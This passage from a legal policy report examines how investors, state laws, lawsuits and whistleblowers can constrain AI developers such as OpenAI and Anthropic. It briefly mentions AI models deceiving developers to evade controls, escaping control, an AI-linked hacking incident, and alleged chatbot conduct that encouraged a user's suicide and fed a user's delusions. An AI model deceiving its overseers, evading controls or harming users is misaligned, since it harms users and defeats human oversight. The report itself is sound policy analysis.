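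The suit made public much that OpenAI's investors could not have obtained through section 220. Before the trial, the court released parts of Brockman's diary in which he worried that it would be a lie to say OpenAI was committed to being a nonprofit if it became a for-profit company a few months later. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that before the independent directors dismissed Altman in 2023, he had sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

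According to *OpenAI Report Card*, other records showed that Altman owned stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The largest, about $1.7 billion, was in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that has been in talks to sell OpenAI electricity. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also held shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

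These interests do not prove that the contracts were bad for OpenAI, and Delaware's 2025 safe harbors may protect the contracts if disinterested directors properly approved them. But a stockholder challenging one would now have a much better starting point. The House Oversight Committee has since opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look at Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists.

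Musk spent far more on lawyers than an ordinary donor could, and he had a commercial reason to do so. A donor without a rival AI company would probably not have reached a trial.

### Developers with no charity above them

If no charity controls Acme, no attorney general has the job of representing the people its public benefit purpose is meant to help. Bonta could still bring the kind of suit he brought against OpenAI, because unfair competition and public nuisance law cover any business. Florida's attorney general has no role in supervising OpenAI's charity. He still sued OpenAI and Altman in June over alleged harm to consumers, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). But Acme would not have to meet an attorney general every quarter or warn one before changing its purpose, and no committee outside its own board could stop a release. Safe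 Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab appear to be in this position.

Members of the public can bring a narrower version of Bonta's claim. In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together, asking for a court order against what they consider unsafe development (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). The groups rely on the same unfair competition law as Bonta, so their claim doesn't depend on a charity being in control, which is the case at only one of the five companies. Unlike him, they must show that they lost money or property because of the developers' conduct.

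## What do large investors secure, and can their own shareholders push them?

Large investors in a private AI developer rarely need to sue, because they bargain for influence before they invest. Their contracts can give them a seat on the board, a veto over a sale, or the right to hold back later payments. The terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and their investors have made public mostly concern revenue, computing capacity and corporate structure. Several of the biggest investors also sell the developers computing power, so they earn more when a developer grows faster.

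Many of these investors are listed companies whose shareholders can sue them. Such a suit can recover money for the investor or show what its directors knew about the developer, but it can't make the developer do anything.

### What an investor can bargain for

Suppose a cloud-computing company agrees to invest $10 billion in Acme while Acme is private. It pays $4 billion at once and will pay $3 billion more when Acme's annual revenue reaches $20 billion. It will pay the last $3 billion in stages, as Acme starts using new data centers. In return, Acme promises to rent computing power from the company, to let one of the company's executives attend board meetings, and not to sell itself to a rival without the company's consent.

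The executive is a board observer, who reads the directors' papers and joins their discussions but has no vote. Observers owe the company no fiduciary duties, whereas a director must put Acme's interests ahead of those of the investor that chose him. Microsoft gained an observer's seat at OpenAI after the November 2023 crisis and gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were looking into the partnership. Venture funds usually insist on a full board seat. Fan and Nguyen cite an estimate that the lead investor supplies 30% to 80% of a funding round, and it often sets the terms.

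Vetoes normally cover a fixed list of decisions. In a typical venture-backed company, holders of most of the preferred stock must agree before the company sells itself or issues shares that rank above theirs. The investors' director may also have to approve large loans, a change of business, or a license of important technology. These lists do not normally include product releases, so the cloud company could not have stopped Acme's half-tested release.

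The wording of an investor's veto also matters, because a company can sometimes reach the same result through a different kind of deal. Two former stockholders of Groq, a private maker of AI chips, have sued its directors over a roughly $20 billion deal with Nvidia. They allege, as Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* reports, that the directors handed over Groq's technology and engineers without a stockholder vote or an effort to get the best price. An investor with a contractual veto only over mergers might have no say in a deal like that.

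Staged payments give an investor leverage after it has signed, and they can also change a developer's incentives. If the early release wins Acme $2 billion in new business, Acme reaches the $20 billion target and gets its next $3 billion sooner. This gives Acme one more reason to skip a test, even though the cloud company never asked it to.

Preferred stock makes venture funds more tolerant of risk, because they get their money back first if someone buys the company. Say a fund pays $100 million for 5% of Acme, which later sells for $1 billion. Its 5% would be worth $50 million, but it can usually take back its $100 million before holders of common stock get anything. If Acme sells for $100 billion, the fund converts its shares to common stock and collects $5 billion. An Acme engineer who owns common stock has the same kind of upside without the protection.

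Funds also need a way to turn their shares into cash. The venture industry's model agreement, NVCA (2025), provides for sales of the company and for direct listings, in which a company puts its shares on an exchange without an offering run by a bank. After a few years, large investors can usually also demand that the company register their shares for sale to the public, which gives them some control over when a private developer has to start publishing reports.

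### How a contract can bind the board

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts directors in charge of the company, so it was unclear how much of their power they could sign away to a stockholder. Just before its 2014 IPO, the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed to get its founder Ken Moelis's approval in advance for 18 kinds of decision. In February 2024 Travis Laster, the judge who had also decided the Fugue case, ruled that these vetoes together left the board with too little authority, and that the company had to put them in its charter if it wanted them.

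This distinction matters because a charter is a public document that stockholders vote to amend, while a private company can sign a contract without telling most of its stockholders.

Lawmakers reversed the rule within months. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) added section 122(18), which took effect that August. A corporation can now promise a current or future stockholder that it will not take certain actions, that it will get someone's consent before taking them, or that it or its directors will act in a particular way. The board decides what the company should receive in return, and a stockholder can sue if the company breaks its promise.

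The statute sets some limits. A court won't enforce a promise that contradicts the company's charter, or one that Delaware law would not allow in a charter. A company can also use its charter to give up the power to sign such contracts. Directors still owe fiduciary duties when they decide whether to sign a contract or keep to it.

The new section covers older contracts but not lawsuits already pending, so the Moelis case continued under the old law. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling because the pension fund that brought the case had waited nearly ten years to sue. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the court did not decide whether the vetoes were valid. That hardly matters for new contracts, since section 122(18) allows such vetoes.

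In *Contract Rights and Control*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2025) argue that lawmakers overlooked these contracts when they redefined "controlling stockholder" in March 2025. A controlling stockholder owes fiduciary duties to the other stockholders, who can sue if it abuses its position. The definition now generally covers only investors that have at least a third of the votes or can choose most of the directors. An investor outside the definition could therefore hold vetoes over much of what a developer does without owing the other stockholders those duties.

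Acme could also use Section 122(18) to promote safety, by promising a stockholder that it would not release a model until an outside tester had finished its checks. The stockholder could be a charity with a single share, since the statute sets no minimum. If the charity learned that Acme was about to skip the checks, it could ask a court to stop the release without having to prove that any director had acted in bad faith. This would be a far stronger claim than the engineer's, but Acme would have to choose to make the promise. No frontier developer appears to have published a contract of this kind.

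### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft and OpenAI published a summary of their new terms when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft would keep receiving part of OpenAI's revenue until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had developed AGI. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products ran until 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the summary did not define. The companies have renegotiated several times and may have changed some of these terms since.

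Anthropic's terms became public with its registration statement, to which it attached 33 exhibits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes what they added to the prospectus:

- Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets.
- Money from Amazon depends on computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains that Amazon's credit facility opens as Amazon delivers that capacity, and that it ends 30 months after the listing, which would be in May 2029.
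- Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%.
- The chipmaker Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent for chips. They pay 9% interest, or 13% during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period".
- Two charities that own Anthropic stock have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei.

Google also has an option to buy $10 billion of non-voting stock at the IPO price. Any purchase would reduce what Google must provide under a separate financing facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

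The table puts these terms next to two that OpenAI's investors obtained before its restructuring.

| Term | What triggers it | What the trigger concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Google's $30 billion for Anthropic | Anthropic meets revenue targets | Revenue |
| Google's $10 billion stock option | Anthropic's IPO | Listing |
| Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic | Amazon delivers computing capacity | Computing |
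| Amazon's 12% limit | Amazon's stake would rise above it | Control |
| Broadcom's notes | Anthropic owes rent on chips | Computing |
| Investors' right to renegotiate OpenAI's 2024 notes | OpenAI fails to restructure within two years | Control and returns |
| SoftBank's $22.5 billion for OpenAI | OpenAI completes its restructuring | Control and returns |
| End of Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | A panel confirms AGI | Capability |

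None of these triggers concerns safety. The closest is the panel's decision on AGI, which is about how capable OpenAI's models are. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its agreements, including the revenue targets, so the hidden text could contain a safety condition. But SEC rules let a company hide only immaterial information, and it would be hard to argue that a clause allowing Google to withhold $30 billion after a safety failure is immaterial. Financing contracts also commonly let an investor withhold money after severe damage to the business. A catastrophe might count, but the investor could withhold money only after the harm had happened.

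Limits on ownership reduce an investor's influence. Siegler's *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake* discusses a *New York Times* report based on unredacted court documents from Anthropic's lawyers. According to those documents, Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, could own no more than 15%, and had no votes, board seat or board observer. Amazon's position is less clear. In June, Fortune (2026) cited estimates that Amazon's stake was in the mid-to-high teens, above its 12% limit. The estimates may have been too high, or the limit may count only some kinds of shares.

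### Would investors slow a developer down?

Large investors have good reason to care about safety because they could lose so much. Before Anthropic listed, Fortune put Amazon's stake at $135 billion to $160 billion. If a disaster ruined Anthropic, Amazon would lose more than almost any other shareholder. Amazon's executives can also raise concerns directly with Anthropic's, which a former employee with 5,000 shares can't expect to do.

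Amazon earns money from Anthropic's growth in other ways, however. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Online marketplaces run by cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon's profits also rise when Anthropic raises money at a higher price. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion pre-tax gain on its stake, including $12.3 billion from revaluing its holdings after a funding round. A delay for safety testing would put some of this income at risk right away, while the accident it might prevent is uncertain and might happen at another company.

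Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In theory, an investor with stakes in competing developers has less reason to want a race, because the developers often take customers from one another. But a race also makes every developer buy more chips and computing power, which these investors sell. They might accept safety rules that slowed all developers equally, since none of their holdings would fall behind, but they have much less reason to ask one developer to wait.

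Even a cautious investor might lack the means to act. According to Anthropic's registration statement, Google and Amazon mainly hold its non-voting stock, which generally converts to voting stock only when sold to an unrelated buyer. Their best remaining source of influence is their money, which Anthropic needs less than it did. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand in October, before the IPO.

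The one public fight between a developer's board and its investors offers little evidence that investors restrain developers. Within three days of OpenAI's board dismissing Altman in 2023, Microsoft offered to hire the staff, before anyone outside the board could have known the full reasons for the dismissal. Investors will probably press a developer over failures that drive away customers, such as the one that led the bank to leave Acme. They have much less reason to object to a risk that falls mainly on hospital patients.

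### The Tesla suit over xAI

A shareholder who can't influence a private developer may be able to sue a listed company connected to it. Tesla shareholders tried this in June 2024 over Elon Musk's decision to start xAI the year before, while he was Tesla's chief executive.

The plaintiffs argued that Musk had been disloyal to Tesla, because directors and executives may not take for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to their company. Musk had told investors for years that AI was central to Tesla's future, then built an AI company that he, not Tesla, owned. Quartz reported that the plaintiffs accused him of "brazen disloyalty" for diverting AI talent and resources, and accused Tesla's board of failing to protect the company. He had allegedly diverted at least 11 Tesla employees and thousands of Nvidia chips that Tesla had ordered. The plaintiffs, who included a Cleveland pension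 fund for bakers and truck drivers, wanted Musk to hand his xAI shares to Tesla, according to the Tesla accessories seller Basenor's *xAI-Tesla 'Digital Optimus' Deal Could Sink Musk in Court* (2026).

The complaint also cited Musk's 2018 departure from OpenAI's board, for which he gave a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work as the reason (Electrek, 2026). If running Tesla conflicted with sitting on the board of a nonprofit AI lab, it is hard to see why it wouldn't conflict with owning a commercial one.

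Musk and the other directors asked the court to dismiss the suit in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025) reported their argument that the plaintiffs were trying to "nitpick" Musk's behavior when they should be grateful for the rise in Tesla's share price. At a hearing that October, the directors' lawyer warned that the court could become "a corporate nanny" if it let the claims about Musk's other projects proceed. In January 2026, with the case still pending, Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI.

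No judge ruled on the question of disloyalty, because the case was decided on where the shareholders had sued. In April 2024, Tesla announced that it would ask shareholders to approve moving its legal home from Delaware to Texas, along with a bylaw requiring derivative suits to be brought in Texas courts. Shareholders filed suits in Delaware on 24 May, 10 June and 13 June, and a shareholder vote approved the move a few hours after the last was filed, before Tesla had received that suit (Foley & Lardner, 2026).

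The suits first went to Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, who had twice rejected Musk's pay package. After his lawyers accused her of bias, she reassigned the cases involving him at random. Judge Bonnie David dismissed all three suits on 13 April 2026. Tesla's shareholders had voted to send such cases to Texas, and David found it "not inequitable to enforce their decision", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). The plaintiffs appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court a month later.

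Unless the appeal succeeds, the pension funds that sued would have to start again in Texas, where they may not be allowed to sue. Since 2025, Texas law has let a listed company bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than a chosen share of its stock, up to 3%, and Tesla quickly chose 3%. At a market value of $1 trillion, that would be $30 billion of stock. Musk and a few index fund managers own that much, but the pension funds own far less.

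SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 also complicated the remedy. A court that agreed with the plaintiffs would now have to decide how much of Musk's SpaceX stock, or its value, belonged to Tesla.

### What a suit against a backer can reach

Musk was on both sides of the conflict at Tesla, which made disloyalty a natural claim. Shareholders of Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet could usually complain only that the investment was risky or that the directors paid too little attention to safety. The business judgment rule protects directors against the first complaint. The second would be an oversight claim about a risk at another company, which is even harder to prove than the engineer's claim about Acme.

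Shareholders would have a stronger case if an executive of the listed company personally owned part of the developer. The company's place of incorporation matters too. Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia are Delaware corporations, but Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State. SoftBank is a Japanese company, so Japanese law governs suits against its directors. Its main listing is in Tokyo, and American securities law doesn't cover shares bought there.

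Disclosure helps shareholders more, because a listed backer has to report on its private investments. In late 2025 Microsoft reported that its stake in OpenAI had reduced its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion, which implied that OpenAI had lost roughly $12 billion in three months, a figure OpenAI had not published. If Microsoft had misstated the effect on its profits and its share price had fallen when the truth came out, its shareholders could have brought a class action, even though OpenAI's own investors could not. Some registered funds also report their stakes in private developers. One valued its Anthropic holding at $134 million before the listing, about 18% of its assets.

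Suppose the cloud company that invested in Acme is listed and incorporated in Delaware. After the hospital break-in, it writes down its stake by $3 billion. One of its shareholders could use section 220 to ask for the board minutes and papers about Acme. If the observer had warned the cloud company's directors about the skipped tests, the papers might record the warning, although confidentiality terms would probably keep them out of the newspapers until someone quoted them in court. The shareholder might learn something about Acme that Acme's own engineer could not.

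The cloud company's shareholder could not sue Acme's directors, because he owns no Acme stock. Delaware sometimes lets a parent company's shareholders sue over wrongs at a subsidiary, but generally only if the parent controls it, and the cloud company has a minority stake. The cloud company could sue Acme as a stockholder, but its board would have a strong commercial reason not to sue one of its biggest customers. To bring the suit on the company's behalf, its shareholders would have to persuade a court that the board could not be trusted to decide whether to sue.

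A settlement might achieve more than a judgment. The cloud company could agree to closer board oversight, as Boeing did after the 737 MAX crashes. Its directors might promise to review a developer's test results before each new payment, or to ask for a safety condition in the next contract. Acme could still refuse and look for another investor.

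## Which laws bind a developer whoever owns it?

Acme can refuse an investor's request for a safety condition in a contract, but it must comply with statutes. State AI laws apply to developers based on the computing power they use and their revenue, so going public does not change a developer's duties under them. People injured by a model can sue its developer, and employees can report what they know, whether or not they own shares.

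### Whom California's law covers

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

The law has two tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly five times what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

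The heavier duties apply only to large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the revenue threshold, and xAI's revenue is counted together with SpaceX's. Safe Superintelligence has no product, so it is probably not a large developer, however much it spends on training. Nvidia's revenue would count toward Safe Superintelligence's total only if Nvidia controlled the company. A private developer can raise billions of dollars and still avoid most of the law until it starts selling something.

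### Safety frameworks and reports on new models

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

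The framework has to cover how the developer decides that a risk is too high, what it does to reduce the risk, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The state doesn't set the thresholds or choose the tests. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach on the grounds that developers have much of the technical expertise and that rules written too early could lock in bad policies. It also gives government bodies a role in checking what developers claim.

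A developer can change its framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Acme could weaken its testing promise the day before a release and explain why 30 days later.

Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions when it releases the model. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

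SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike a Rule 10b-5 suit, a case over such a statement does not require an investor who relied on it and lost money. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt.

### Reporting incidents

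Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, covering harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes, and theft or loss of control of a model that leads to death or bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

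California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, has called a mistake (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

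OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came about a week before the legislature finished its work for the year, and the law's definition of an incident does not appear to have changed since.

Acme would probably not have to report the theft of the hospital's records either, because it physically hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

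### Penalties and enforcement

A large developer that breaks these rules, including by not following its own framework, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers dropped liability and safety provisions from the bill after the tech industry lobbied.

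Suppose Acme is covered and its testing promise is part of its framework. The attorney general could sue over the half-tested release without proving that it caused the break-in or that the directors acted in bad faith. That case would be much easier to prove than the engineer's oversight claim. But if the release wins Acme $2 billion in new business, a $1 million penalty is 0.05% of that. Even if the attorney general found several violations, such as a false statement in Acme's report on the model, the total would still be small.

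The engineer might gain more from the finding than the state does from the penalty, because she could then argue that the directors failed to monitor legal compliance, rather than just a business risk.

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The best-known accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Companies can word their own frameworks loosely, which leaves regulators having to prove what the wording meant.

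Attorney General Bonta's November suit against OpenAI rests on unfair competition and nuisance law instead.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, according to Davis Polk, and the same $500 million revenue threshold determines which developers count as large.

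According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties.

New York is stricter than California in two ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, can also write further rules, so the state could expand developers' duties without passing another law. But New York's act doesn't add whistleblower protections like California's. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

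### Safety reports and financial reports

SB 53 and the SEC's rules make different things public. The table compares what an outsider can learn under each.

| Subject | SB 53, for a large developer, private or listed | SEC filings, for a listed company |
|---|---|---|
| How it tests for catastrophic risk | A framework, and a summary for each new model | Only if material to investors |
| Serious incidents | A confidential report to the state; yearly anonymized summaries from 2027 | Only if material to investors |
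| Revenue, losses and spending commitments | Nothing | Quarterly and annual reports |
| Directors, executive pay and voting control | Only how it governs its safety work | Detailed |
| Deals between the company and its executives | Nothing | Generally those above $120,000 |
| Who can sue over a false statement | The attorney general | The SEC, and investors who bought or sold shares |

An outsider needs both kinds of information to judge whether a developer will keep its promises. OpenAI's framework might describe a careful test, but it doesn't show how much money the company would lose by waiting for the results. SB 53 also doesn't require OpenAI to reveal its executives' stakes in its suppliers, which came out in Musk's lawsuit. Anthropic now publishes both kinds of report, but neither includes the testers' full results.

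### Suits by injured users and families

Someone harmed by a model can sue its developer without owning a share, and can use discovery to demand emails and test results that shareholders could rarely get under section 220. A hospital patient whose case survived an early motion to dismiss could ask for everything relevant to the skipped checks. A judge could keep the documents confidential, but lawyers could still use them at trial.

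The main test of this route is a group of cases against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued the company and Altman in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release the model before a Google launch, which is close to what Acme did. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

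Seven more suits followed in California courts that November, four of them over deaths. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have also sued. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months before the shooting but had not told the police.

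None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. Megan Garcia's case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, is the closest guide to what might happen. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of it and declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

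Discovery has so far made little of OpenAI's internal material public. The most striking evidence has come from conversations saved in users' accounts. Lawyers for Adams's estate accused OpenAI of withholding her son's complete chat history, and OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of people who attended their son's memorial. Musk's suit revealed more, partly because it went to trial. A family that settled would probably have to keep the documents it received confidential.

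Acme's patients would have a harder case than these families. Criminals stole their records, so Acme would argue that it isn't responsible for other people's crimes. The patients would have to show that Acme owed them a duty of care and that finishing the checks would probably have prevented the theft. Many would have no measurable loss. They might cite a breach of SB 53 as evidence of negligence, though no court appears to have ruled on that. Their one advantage over Acme's customers is that they never accepted its terms of use, so they haven't agreed to private arbitration.

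A successful injury suit can also help shareholders. If Acme had to pay the patients $300 million, its engineer could point to a definite loss to the company, and the trial record might show what the directors knew.

### Whistleblowers

Much of what outsiders know about safety inside private developers has come from employees. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The law does not protect them for giving information to a newspaper.

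It also doesn't cover most of the staff, only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Acme's tester would have qualified while he worked there, but a salesperson who overheard that the checks were unfinished would not have. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, though a dangerous model may not violate any law.

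Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update officers and directors on the reports every quarter. If Acme's testers had used such a channel, its directors would have heard about safety testing by the next quarterly update. They could then have acted on the warning. If they had ignored it, the engineer would have had a stronger oversight claim.

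The SEC's rule against obstructing whistleblowers, Rule 21F-17, is broader and also binds private companies. A company can violate the rule just by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop a report. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI alleged that the company's agreements required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower awards, which can be 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects in a large case.

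Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so an employee can't sue over an illegal agreement. The rule also protects only reports about securities violations. Acme's tester could tell the SEC that the company had misled investors about its testing policy, but the rule would not protect the tester for reporting only that the model was dangerous.

Private companies can also use equity to discourage former staff from speaking out. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on forecasting and governance, had refused to sign. OpenAI then said it would not take anyone's vested equity and released former employees from the promise. Former employees of listed companies still risk less by speaking out, because they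 can normally sell their shares without the company's permission.

Employees also have more legal protection if their company is listed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects whistleblowers at private companies too, but only if they have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). If a private company fires an employee for telling only her manager that investors have been misled, she has no claim under either law.

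### Federal attempts to override state law

State laws like SB 53 have survived several attempts in Washington to block them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). Republican leaders then tried to add a ban to the annual defense bill but gave up in December (PYMNTS, *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill*, 2025).

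A week later President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that hindered what the order called a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the government would have to persuade a court to do so. It does not appear to have sued over SB 53.

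In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that paired federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). They introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It too would have displaced state rules on how companies develop frontier models, but states could still have regulated how people use them, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

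By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

### The three bills before Congress

Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

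| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would check the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Original version in House committee since July; since revised | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Announced on 3 December | Independent verification organizations | Approval required before release |
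| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards and liability for harm to others |

All three appear to treat private and listed developers alike. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sorted companies by computing power, revenue and spending. A developer that passed 10^26 operations would have to report on its models and on incidents. One with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published framework and an annual independent audit. The strictest tier would cover about five companies. These thresholds would cover some developers that SB 53 treats as small, though Safe Superintelligence would not need an audit until it had revenue.

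The same version would also allow heavier penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, and let state attorneys general who opted in enforce it alongside the federal government (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). If Acme's half-tested model stayed on sale for the two months before the break-in, the maximum for one continuing violation would be about $60 million.

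The SAFE AI Act would do most for outsiders, by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would clearly benefit. Acme's patients might not, since the criminals intended the theft and the model did what they asked. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Hashim and colleagues consider delay its biggest problem. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

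For now, the federal government relies on requests. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the summer 2026 launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released the model broadly after the administration approved. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The government can make such requests of private and listed companies alike, but outsiders can't go to court if a company refuses.

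Any of the three bills not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the present Congress ends, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

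## How much do shareholder suits achieve at listed AI developers?

Listing gives a developer's investors a workable class action, which no state AI law gives them. How much the shareholders of a private developer miss depends on what these suits achieve. Roughly half of them fail, and the rest usually recover a small fraction of what investors lost. Shareholders have also won settlements in suits against the directors of Alphabet and Meta, after nearly four and eight years respectively, but neither settlement paid them anything directly. A listed company can also use its bylaws to try to block most such suits, as xAI's owner, SpaceX, has done.

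### How often investors sue and what they recover

Two consulting firms, Cornerstone Research and NERA, count securities class actions in the United States. The figures below come from two Cornerstone Research reports, *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) and *Record High Median Securities Class Action Settlement Amount Amid Slower Settlement Activity*, and from NERA data reported in Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026).

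| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New suits | 121 in the first half of 2026, up from 93 in the previous six months | Cornerstone Research |
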